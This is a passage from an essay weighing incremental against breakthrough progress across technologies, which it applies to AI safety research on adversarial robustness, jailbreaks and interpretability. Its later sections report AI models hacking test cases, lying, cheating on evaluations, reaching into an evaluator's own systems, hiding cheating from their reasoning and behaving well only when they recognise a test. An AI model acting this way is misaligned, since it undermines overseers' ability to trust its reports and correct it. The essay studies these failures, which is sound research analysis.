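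These objections are strong against any single figure, including the 7,000 years. They also make the averages less reliable, because other reasonable metrics would have given different averages. But the results don't seem completely arbitrary, since AI Impacts set out to find jumps, tried several metrics for many of its cases, and still found no large, robust discontinuity in 26 of its 38 trends.

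### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, looked for discontinuities in the history of 50 technologies. He tried not to pick technologies because they had jumped, so he took them from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading up on each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the sample).

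Sempere didn't require a measurable trend to count a technology as a discontinuity. He counted radar, for example, because it improved so quickly during the Second World War that German submarines became much less effective, although engineers made the sets better gradually. His approach avoids having to choose one metric, but it relies on the judgement of one person who was interested in discontinuities and worked mostly from encyclopaedia articles.

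Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for being large and robust. That would be 4 out of 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure. An AI Impacts researcher also pointed out that the entries on the list vary greatly in breadth. Robotics contains hundreds of technologies, any of which could have a jump, while condoms are a single product. The base rate for a narrow technology may therefore be lower than Sempere's figures suggest.

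A technology picked without knowing its history might have roughly a 10–30% chance of having had a large, clear jump at some point on record, depending on how broadly one defines the technology. The chance in any given year is far smaller. AI Impacts found that trends averaged about one such jump every thousand years, though its longest trends include many centuries with little data. Sempere estimated a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that have a jump at some point, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later.

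### Growth across the whole economy

Surveys of inventions leave out most of what businesses do. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, studied nearly the whole US private economy outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They asked how much productivity growth came from firms that improved their own products, from firms that took over a rival's market with a better product, and from entirely new kinds of product.

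Nobody records this directly, so they inferred it from changes in employment. In their model, a firm that improves its own product gains a few workers at its rivals' expense. A firm that takes over a rival's product grows suddenly, and the rival shrinks or closes. The actual records contain many more small changes in employment than takeovers alone would produce, but also more severe job losses than firms would suffer if everyone only improved their own products. Garcia-Macia and colleagues looked for the mixture that fitted best:

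| Source of productivity growth | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Firms taking over rivals' products | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New kinds of product | 13% | 9% | 5% |

These figures show who made an improvement but give little information about how large it was, so they are weak evidence that progress comes in small steps. Google's adoption of Rust would count as a firm improving its own product, although it was a breakthrough in preventing memory errors. A shop that beats its neighbour with slightly lower prices would count as a takeover. The model also assumes that improvements of both kinds have the same average size.

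That average size was 7.5% in the first decade, but it is weak evidence of small steps because it mostly follows from the model's assumptions. The model uses five-year periods, and in the best fit every product improved once per period. Better products raised productivity by about 1.4% a year, or a little over 7% in five years, so the average step had to be about that large. Many tiny improvements or a few big ones could have produced the same growth. Large businesses such as retail chains are another problem, since the study may count the opening of a new Walmart as an innovation.

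The study provides fairly good evidence that established firms produced most of the growth. It estimates their share at 68% in the first decade and 79% in the last. Newcomers that overturn an industry therefore account for a minority of growth, whether it comes in small steps or large ones.

### Most steps are small, but a few carry much of the value

Studies of individual inventions find that value is spread much less evenly. Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000), in *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on the returns from patents and other innovations. Depending on the set, the most valuable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the total. They concluded that a research programme with many failures may still be a good one, because a few large successes can pay for the rest.

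In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist argues instead that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, with an occasional bigger one. He says the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onward, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. His main evidence is citations, which he uses to measure how much each research paper contributed. The most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. The distribution also has nearly the same shape in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson therefore sees no reason to expect AI to progress in unusually large jumps.

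Citations may be a poor measure of the size of an advance. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that they reflect a paper's rank within its field. A field with one enormous discovery would then have the same distribution of citations as a field with only modest ones. Also, a paper that makes a hundred others obsolete doesn't necessarily receive a hundred times as many citations.

Some arithmetic helps reconcile the two views. Suppose the least valuable step is worth 1, and the probability that a step is worth more than *x* is *x*⁻ᵃ. This is a Pareto distribution, and a smaller exponent *a* means that very valuable steps are more common. The most valuable fraction *p* of steps are those worth at least *p*^(−1/*a*). On average, they are worth *p*^(−1/*a*) times as much as the average step, so they hold *p*^(1 − 1/*a*) of the total value.

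With an exponent of 1.5, the top 1% of steps hold 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the value. With 1.16, they hold about 53%:

| | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps worth less than the average | 81% | 90% |
| Value held by the smaller half of steps | 21% | 9% |
| Value held by the top 10% | 46% | 73% |
| Value held by the top 1% | 22% | 53% |

The typical step is small in both columns, but Hanson's description fits the first better because most of the value there lies outside the top tenth. The figures from Scherer and Harhoff correspond to exponents between about 1.5 and 1.03, so their most even data set is close to the first column and their most unequal is more unequal than the second.

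The scale of measurement also matters, because earnings from inventions add up while improvements to one technology mostly multiply. If the factors by which steps multiply performance follow a Pareto distribution, the top 1% of steps account for only about 6% of the total improvement on a log scale, whatever the exponent. A technology can therefore improve quite smoothly on a log scale even if a few of its inventions earn most of the money.

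Neither calculation allows for steps that depend on one another. Hanson says that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work, and a reader of his blog gave the first atomic bomb as an extreme example. None of the improvements behind it could produce a nuclear explosion on its own, but together they produced one equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT.

Rare, valuable steps are also easy to miss. A record of 50 steps has about a 60% chance of containing none from the top 1%. With an exponent of 1.16, those top steps hold more than half the value, but a researcher who studied a record without them would see only steady, modest progress. Someone who studied only famous inventions would instead miss the small steps.

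## When small steps are enough

The cases differ in how much of the gain came from one large step and in how easily people could test a change. The last two columns below are rough judgements about a typical small change.

| Case and measure | Total gain | Years | Log share of largest step | Time to test a small change | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, best duty | 18 times | 75 | 22% (separate condenser) | Months | Wasted coal |
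| Oil cracking, labour | 140 times | 42 | 36% (Fluid process) | Weeks to months | Lost output |
| Solar modules, cost | 27 times | 32 | Under 20% (any one variable) | Weeks to months | Faulty modules |
| Stockfish 7 to 14, rating | 400 points | 5 | 22% (neural network) | Days | Computer time |
| SAT solvers, formulas solved | 13 or 20 times | 30 | 66% or 40% (clause learning, up to Chaff) | Hours to days | Computer time |
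| Childhood leukaemia, deaths | 8 times | 50 | 34% (gains to the late 1970s) | Years | Relapses and deaths |
| Cystic fibrosis, predicted survival | 34 to 66 years | 21 | 63%, in years of life (period of the new drugs) | Months | Harm to patients, lost time |
| Flying, risk of death | 39 times | 48 | Unknown | Years | At worst, a crash |
| Cars, deaths per mile | 5 times | 52 | About 25% (seat belts) | Years | Injuries and deaths |
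| Android, memory vulnerabilities | Over 4 times | 5 | Unknown, probably most (Rust) | Months to years | A flaw attackers can use |
| Language models, training methods | 3,360 times | 11 | 72% (Transformer) | Hours to days | Computer time |
| NanoGPT contest, training time | 33 times | 2 | Unknown (average step about 1%) | Minutes | Computer time |

In six of the nine cases with a figure, the largest step produced clearly less than half of the gain. Language models are the main exception, but their figure depends on the method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, used the results of published models to compare Transformers with other designs. It estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2 times, or about 20% of the total on a log scale, though any gain from 3.3 to 45.7 times (12% to 39%) would fit the data. Gundlach and colleagues trained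 both designs themselves, but had to extrapolate from very small models.

Fields where ideas can be tested quickly seem to progress faster, but they don't seem to rely less on a single large step. The NanoGPT contestants could test an idea in minutes, and they achieved in about two years a gain that took solar manufacturers three decades, although the comparison favours software because it doesn't have to be manufactured. Researchers could test SAT solvers and small language models within days, yet both fields owe a lot to one step. Leukaemia trials took years, but about two-thirds of the fall in deaths still came from small steps.

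### A model of parts that depend on one another

James McNerney and three colleagues proposed an explanation for why some technologies improve faster than others. Their model, in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treats a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. Each attempt at an improvement has four stages:

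1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components that depend on it.
3. Draw new costs at random for the whole group.
4. Keep the new costs if the group's total is lower, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose first that no component depends on any other, and that a new version of a component is equally likely to have any cost between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, a new version has a 10% chance of being cheaper, and a cheaper version costs half as much on average. At a cost of 0.05, the chance is 5%, so a success still halves the cost on average but takes twice as many attempts to find. The average cost after *t* attempts is exactly 1/(1 + *t*), which is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99.

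Now suppose that three components must change together. Their new costs have to come out low at the same time, so when the group's cost halves, the next success becomes eight times as rare instead of twice as rare. In general, after many attempts the cost is proportional to *t*⁻ᵅ, where

α = 1/(γ*d*)

Here *d* is the number of components that change together, including the one picked, and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. In the examples so far, γ is 1. With independent components, α is 1, so each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 1 − 2⁻¹, or 50%. With three components changing together, α is 1/3, so each doubling cuts it by 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%. A tenfold fall in cost therefore takes ten times as many attempts when components are independent and a thousand times as many when three change together.

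The formula doesn't include the total number of components. A machine with a thousand components takes longer to start improving than one with ten, but in the long run it improves at the same rate if each change involves the same small number of components.

A cut of 21% per doubling is close to the typical learning curve. This is encouraging for the model, but it doesn't show that real parts are linked in groups of three, because independent components with a γ of 3 would give the same curve and γ is hard to measure separately. McNerney and his colleagues proposed comparing engineers' maps of which parts affect which with the cost histories of the same products, but didn't do it. The comparison would also require deciding what counts as a part, since a map of a car's main systems and a map of its individual components would give different values of *d*.

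Most real designs are uneven, which creates bottlenecks. A component can improve through a change to any part that affects it, so the easiest of these routes sets its pace. In the long run, the whole technology improves only as fast as its slowest component. The researchers simulated a design of seven components in which one could improve only when four components changed at once, while the others needed changes to at most two. That component came to dominate the total cost, which hardly moved for long stretches and then dropped sharply when an attempt succeeded. In another design, four components were equally slow to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily.

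So the model can produce either the field Wentworth describes or the one Greenblatt describes, depending on how the parts are connected. It also produces sudden drops through ordinary trial and error, with no new working principle, which is another reason not to treat every discontinuity as a breakthrough.

The model leaves out a lot, though. Inventors in the model try things at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts. Costs can always fall closer to zero, so the model can't represent a design that runs into a limit. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind also ignore the exchange between science and technology, which seems fair given how much solar manufacturers borrowed from the semiconductor industry.

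### When the parts stay the same but fit together differently

The connections between components never change in the model, but engineers sometimes change them. Henderson and Clark (1990) argue in *Architectural Innovation* that such a change can badly damage established firms even when it looks minor. Their simplest example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. For that company, a better blade would be an incremental innovation, central air conditioning a radical one, and a portable fan an architectural one. The portable fan has the same main parts, but the motor now sits in the room with the blade, so the motor's size and weight matter in new ways.

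They also describe modular innovation, which replaces the idea behind one part without changing the connections between parts. Stockfish's neural network was close to this, which is why the program kept the improvements to its search.

Their main evidence comes from aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. Early aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage both. Kasper Instruments had about half of the market for these contact aligners by 1973. Over the previous five years, its engineers had reduced the smallest feature their machines could print from 15 microns to 5 through steady small improvements.

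In 1973 Kasper began selling an aligner that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. On a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets this gap only had to separate the two while the operator lined them up, so its accuracy hardly mattered. On the new aligner, it had to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer, and how well it did this depended on how it fitted together with the rest of the machine. Kasper modified its old mechanism only slightly. When customers complained about accuracy, the company blamed errors in their wafer processing, which had been the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners.

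Canon then brought out a similar machine with a redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper's engineers called it a copy of their own because they judged it by the criteria they had developed for contact aligners. Kasper left the industry in 1981. By 1986 Canon had made 67% of all sales of such machines and Kasper 8%.

The industry went through four architectural changes, and each time the leading firm lost its position. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it had several such episodes, so their study can't show how common those episodes are. They also relied heavily on interviews with people who already knew which machines had succeeded, and Kasper had other problems, including several changes of management. But the details about the gap mechanism are specific enough to make their explanation convincing.

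Architectural innovation is less wasteful than the choice of Interstate 5 in Wentworth's parable. Much of what engineers knew about lenses, light sources and masks carried over from one generation of aligners to the next. Their knowledge of which connections mattered went out of date, and this was harder to notice because the parts looked familiar. In the 1970s, one carmaker's engineers designed a bonnet in a new, thinner steel using methods that had always worked with ordinary steel, though nobody knew quite why. The new bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations.

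### Four conditions

Taken together, the cases and the model suggest that small steps are enough when:

- **the parts are separable**, so that improving one rarely spoils another
- **people have a trusted and cheap measure of success**
- **they can survive their failures** and learn from them
- **the working principle is far from its limit**.

Cornish engines don't fit the condition about separable parts well, because their duty depended on the boiler, the steam pressure, the engine and the pumps together. Small steps still doubled the duty of the best engines after 1821, because the mines measured whole engines. Some engineers also kept building compound engines after most had settled on a single cylinder. Nuvolari thinks this probably helped the district avoid being stuck with a design that was better only than similar ones. Dependence between parts therefore slows progress by small steps,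 as the formula predicts, but needn't stop it.

It did stop them in Newcomen's engine, where saving fuel and giving full power made opposite demands on a single part, the cylinder.

Doctors treating childhood leukaemia had a measure that everyone trusted, but using it took large, slow trials. They still made steady progress, so a measure that is slow to use mainly causes delay. Trusting the wrong measure is more dangerous. Kasper's engineers had good criteria for contact aligners and kept applying them after the job had changed. A team that does this can record real improvements for years without getting better at what it now needs to do.

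The cases can't show whether small steps would work without a good measure. The table only includes technologies with a long record of results, so it leaves out fields that never agreed on what to measure. Some of those fields may have progressed anyway, and others may have taken many small steps without making overall progress.

Flying meets the condition about failures even though a crash can kill everyone on board, because the rest of the fleet survives and benefits from the investigation. For progress to continue, enough people and equipment must remain to make the next attempt, and those people must be able to find out what went wrong. The condition would fail if a single accident could destroy the whole system, even if accidents were rare.

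The limit that matters is also easy to misjudge, because a technology can be close to the limit of its own design while still far from the limit set by physics. A pound of good coal releases roughly 11 million foot-pounds of heat, so Smeaton's best engine turned about 1% of its heat into useful work. The theoretical limit was about 16%, by the formula later derived from Carnot's work. Most of that improvement was out of reach for any engine that, like Newcomen's, cooled its cylinder at every stroke. An engineer who had known the formula might have overestimated how much Newcomen's engine could be improved.

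### What people can know in advance

The amount of testing needed is the easiest thing to know beforehand. Doctors can calculate how many patients a trial needs, and Stockfish's developers know roughly how many games it takes to detect a difference of two rating points. It is harder to know whether the measure will still be right after the design changes.

Researchers can also check separability directly by changing several parts one at a time and then all together, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the Transformer. The check takes fairly few resources, but it only covers the present arrangement of the parts. Engineers at Perkin-Elmer, which led the market for a later kind of aligner, correctly forecast how the individual components of their machine and a rival design would improve, but they underestimated the rival because they missed how its improved components would work together.

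People can often tell in advance whether they could survive a familiar kind of failure. They can limit a trial to a few patients or test a new engine at one mine. For a kind of failure that nobody has seen, they have to rely on an argument about how far the damage could spread.

The distance to the limit is usually the hardest to judge. Carnot published the idea behind the efficiency formula 112 years after Newcomen built his first engine, and the formula came about 25 years later. Even an accepted theory can be wrong, as physicists discovered when ceramics became superconducting at temperatures they had thought too high. A slowdown isn't a reliable sign that the limit is near, either. Solar cells gained efficiency more slowly after 2001, but modules kept getting cheaper because factories grew.

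Watt recognised a limit in advance without using thermodynamics. He tried the obvious small fixes first and traced their failure to the cylinder. Small steps that keep failing for the same identifiable reason are probably the best early evidence that a field needs a different design.

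## Results of incremental AI safety research

AI safety has few measured records as long as those of engines or chess programs. The longest is for image classifiers, neural networks that name the object in a picture. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a ship for a frog by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have worked on this weakness for more than a decade, mostly by improving a single method.

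### Image classifiers

RobustBench, the standard public benchmark for adversarial robustness, mainly uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In its best-known test, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still labels correctly after a fixed set of such attacks. An ordinary network labels about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones.

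The scores below are from each year's best leaderboard entries up to early 2024. They come from a copy of the leaderboard that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used as a test question for language models.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | None |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | Real |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | Real |
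| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | Real |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 91.6% | Real |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 50 million artificial |
| Early 2024 | 69.7% | 95.2% | Real, and 50 million artificial |

The 2018 entry used adversarial training, in which the network is attacked throughout training and learns the correct labels for the altered pictures. Adversarial training was the breakthrough, and the leading entries since have refined it. The error rate on attacked pictures fell from 100% to 56% with the 2018 entry and to 29% by 2023. On a log scale, the breakthrough accounts for 47% of that improvement and the refinements for 53%.

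The refinements accumulated. The 2023 winner modified a network design that had led the table since 2020 and trained it with artificial pictures, which other teams had used in 2021. But three-quarters of the progress after 2018 came in the first two years, and the later gains required much more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the 2023 winner used 50 million artificial ones.

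Larger networks also need more computation. One team in 2021 trained networks of three sizes with the same 100 million artificial pictures. The smallest reached 58.5%, the middle one 63.4% and the largest 66.1%. The largest scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the middle one but needed six or seven times as much computation per picture, because it had 2.5 times as many layers and each layer was 1.6 times as wide.

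When RobustBench began in 2020, its founders wrote that after more than 2,000 papers it was still unclear which approaches really worked. Researchers could easily measure a defence's success, but for years they couldn't trust the result. Four defences on the leaderboard, published in 2019 and 2020, have a robust accuracy below 2%. A 2021 entry reached 71.3% against the standard attacks, which would have put it at the top of the table, but a stronger attack cut this to 64.2%.

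Language models have a similar weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A universal jailbreak works on almost any request. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). That is roughly a 40-fold increase, a much faster improvement than any on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. But the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

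### Misbehaviour from one model to the next

Developers also try to stop models from lying, cheating and otherwise misbehaving when no attacker is involved. Some of the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were prone to such behavior. According to the blog post *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked test cases very often (making software tests pass without writing code that works), OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot.

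In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker that compares newer models. One of its measures is how often a model cheats to get a higher score without completing the task, across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. These are some of the tracker's figures:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
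| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures show a wide spread between developers, but not whether each developer's models are improving from one generation to the next. A gain at one company evidently doesn't carry over to the whole industry, even if other companies could use the method that produced it. The range is even wider in the same tracker's tests of resistance to prompts with planted instructions, where attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

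For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI asked models to find hidden codes by hacking into simulated computer systems, and counted it as cheating when they broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less than weaker ones. On one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI concluded that the rate of cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains the model. This is encouraging for incremental research, because developers can keep improving their training methods.

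A falling rate of misbehaviour is harder to interpret. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had dropped to 0%. But according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this pattern as the model ran, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

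Simple arithmetic shows how the two explanations get mixed up. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *m* of situations that it takes to be real, recognises a fraction *q* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The measured rate is then

*m*(1 − *q*)

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time except in tests it recognises, and it recognises none, its measured misbehaviour rate is 10%. If the next model is no better behaved but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1%, the same result a developer would see after really cutting misbehaviour to 1%.

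Suppressing the recognition, as Anthropic did, can separate the two cases, because the measured rate should rise only if recognition was holding it down. However, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that the pattern might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. The team doubts this happened.

In AISI's cheating study, models often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI can often catch cheating by combining manual review with an automated monitor, but it warns that this may work less well as models become more capable. If so, a falling rate of detected misbehaviour would be weaker evidence that models are behaving better.

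Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can evolve their safeguards incrementally alongside their models. He also says developers are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt told the same news site that a lot starts breaking down once models are superhuman.

### The dispute over interpretability

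Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, which could reveal misbehaviour that tests miss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely until late 2025, when it switched to work that it could judge by practical usefulness.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These networks represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people understand. They measured progress by how closely the features reproduced the original activity, and the scores improved, but the team couldn't determine how useful a smaller error was. As at Kasper, the maker of aligners, the measurements improved without showing whether the product met people's current needs.

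Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were also no better at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests than a pattern researchers found by comparing one pair of prompts. They were useful for discovering unexpected things, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person or place, but the team decided that this didn't justify the effort the field was putting in.

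Google DeepMind now recommends that each project have a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones. For example, one group gives a model a hidden goal and another group tries to discover it. The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and, when exploring freely, to stop after a couple of weeks and look for a task that could test what they have found. It warns that a proxy can mislead, because a lie detector that detects only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and miss any deception that mattered.

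Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and understanding its workings to using a proper debugger. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works on current ones.

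Gao thinks the ambitious approach has made measurable progress too. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of connected parts, that contained more than 1,500 channels of internal activity. By late 2025 Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they had trained these models specially to be easier to understand, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary ones. Gao also writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding, which means that none of the progress so far registers on them. He takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to measure progress.

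Several readers questioned whether full understanding was possible. One argued that an AI system absorbs so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all in mind. Another defended Gao by arguing that practical methods are limited, because training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts may only teach the model to hide them. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability by results favours whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

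The comments under Google DeepMind's post nearly repeated the argument between Wentworth and Greenblatt. One commenter objected to a "marginalist mindset" in AI safety and wanted more researchers to attempt basic science, whose results people could trust in advance. The commenter added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from marginalist work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. The first commenter accepted that such engineering might reduce the risk, but thought this would take luck.

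Neither approach has yet shown gains that have built up over several generations of frontier models. The practical approach has the better single result, since the Sonnet 4.5 researchers repaired a test that developers relied on. But a pattern found in one model can't simply be subtracted from the next, so researchers have to find it again each time, although they can reuse the procedure.

### AI agents as safety researchers

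In 2026 researchers connected with Anthropic gave alignment problems to AI agents and let them improve a score through many small changes. The first trial, in April, tested weak-to-strong supervision, or training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This imitates the problem people would face supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scored 60% and the fully trained one 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

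Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, running experiments and sharing their findings, and closed 97% of it for about $18,000. Both figures come from test data whose labels the agents could not see, but the agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked.

The gain carried over only partly to other tasks. The researchers took two ideas the agents had developed for judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and tried them on checking mathematics and computer code. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. One of the agents' top ideas then improved results by only half a point with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own training system, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get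 good enough signals out of the larger model, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents started with.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner designed a broader trial, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each, five agents proposed ways to retrain a small model in about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks and kept another benchmark hidden.

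The gains generalised better this time. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the test conversations in which another AI system invented new scenarios. The choice of benchmarks mattered, because agents that improved their score on only one benchmark didn't find a method that generalised.

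The agents mostly made incremental steps. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach. They also learned from each other, much as Cornish engineers did from *Lean's Engine Reporter*. With a shared forum for results, the agents closed 23% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 17% without the forum, though each figure comes from a single run.

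Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the researchers' best idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, usually by retraining the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

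Some of the improvement may have come with a loss of other abilities. All ten reported models got worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The trial was supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's abilities, but it had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The most ambitious experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on the same kind of automated audit that the researchers used for the final comparison,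 so the result is weaker evidence about new situations than the results on hidden benchmarks. The researchers did reject any set that made the model more likely to detect that it was being tested.

Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They expect progress to slow when dangerous behaviour appears only during work that lasts for days. An agent can try hundreds of half-hour fixes on one chip, but each attempt to fix such behaviour could require many long runs. Capabilities might then improve faster than alignment because they are easier to measure.

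## Whether the record supports betting on incremental safety work

People who cite past technologies in favour of incremental safety research are relying on several premises, most of which they leave unstated:

1. Small steps produced most of the measured gain in past technologies.
2. A researcher's time therefore went further on small steps than on attempts at a breakthrough.
3. AI safety is similar enough to those technologies for the same to hold.
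4. The present paradigm will last until handover, or most small steps will carry over to the next one.
5. People can learn from their failures before they meet one they can't survive.
6. There is enough time for the small steps to add up.

If all six are true, most safety researchers should work on improving present methods.

The record supports fairly well the claim that small steps produce most of the measured gain, since the largest step usually produced less than half of it. But small steps can produce most of the gain and still return less per person. Suppose 95 of every 100 engineers in an industry work on small steps and produce 70% of the gain, while the other five try for breakthroughs and produce 30%. On average, each of those five contributes about eight times as much as each of the 95. Making this comparison for a real technology would require counting everyone who tried for a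 breakthrough and failed, and hardly any of them appear in the records.

### Steam engines, Apollo or P versus NP

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, once drew a scale for how hard AI safety might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with steam engines, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. (P versus NP is a famous mathematical question about whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Early in 2026 a post on LessWrong tried to place AI safety on this scale by counting person-years of work:

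| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 55 years | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 25 years | 3,600–27,000 |

By these estimates, sometime between 1870 and 1900 steam engine safety had received as much work as AI safety has now. By then, inspectors were checking boilers, and physicists had worked out most of thermodynamics. Rocketry reached the same amount between 1945 and 1954, when the best rockets flew about 200 miles and a Moon landing seemed decades away. The post rates AI safety as less advanced than steam engine safety was at the same point but more advanced than rocketry was, and offers a guess that researchers have done 10–20% of the work. That would put the total at 18,000 to 270,000 person-years.

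These figures are very rough. They come mostly from language models, whose answers about AI safety differed quite a lot even when they were given the same data. The comparison also counts only safety work on steam engines but all work on rockets, which makes the gap between the two look bigger.

More basically, counting person-years makes sense only if more people would get the job done sooner. P versus NP had received about a fifth as much work as steam engine safety needed, and mathematicians still hadn't solved it. If AI safety is missing a central idea, as Wentworth believes, the amount of work so far is a poor guide to how much remains. Safety work in most fields means adding precautions layer by layer, so the post's author doubts that one special idea is missing, but admits that one might be.

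Comparing AI safety with successful technologies also introduces a selection bias. Steam engines and solar modules have long records because somebody got them to work. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that researchers in many fields choose problems that are just out of reach, whereas people chose AI alignment because it was important, without making sure that it was soluble.

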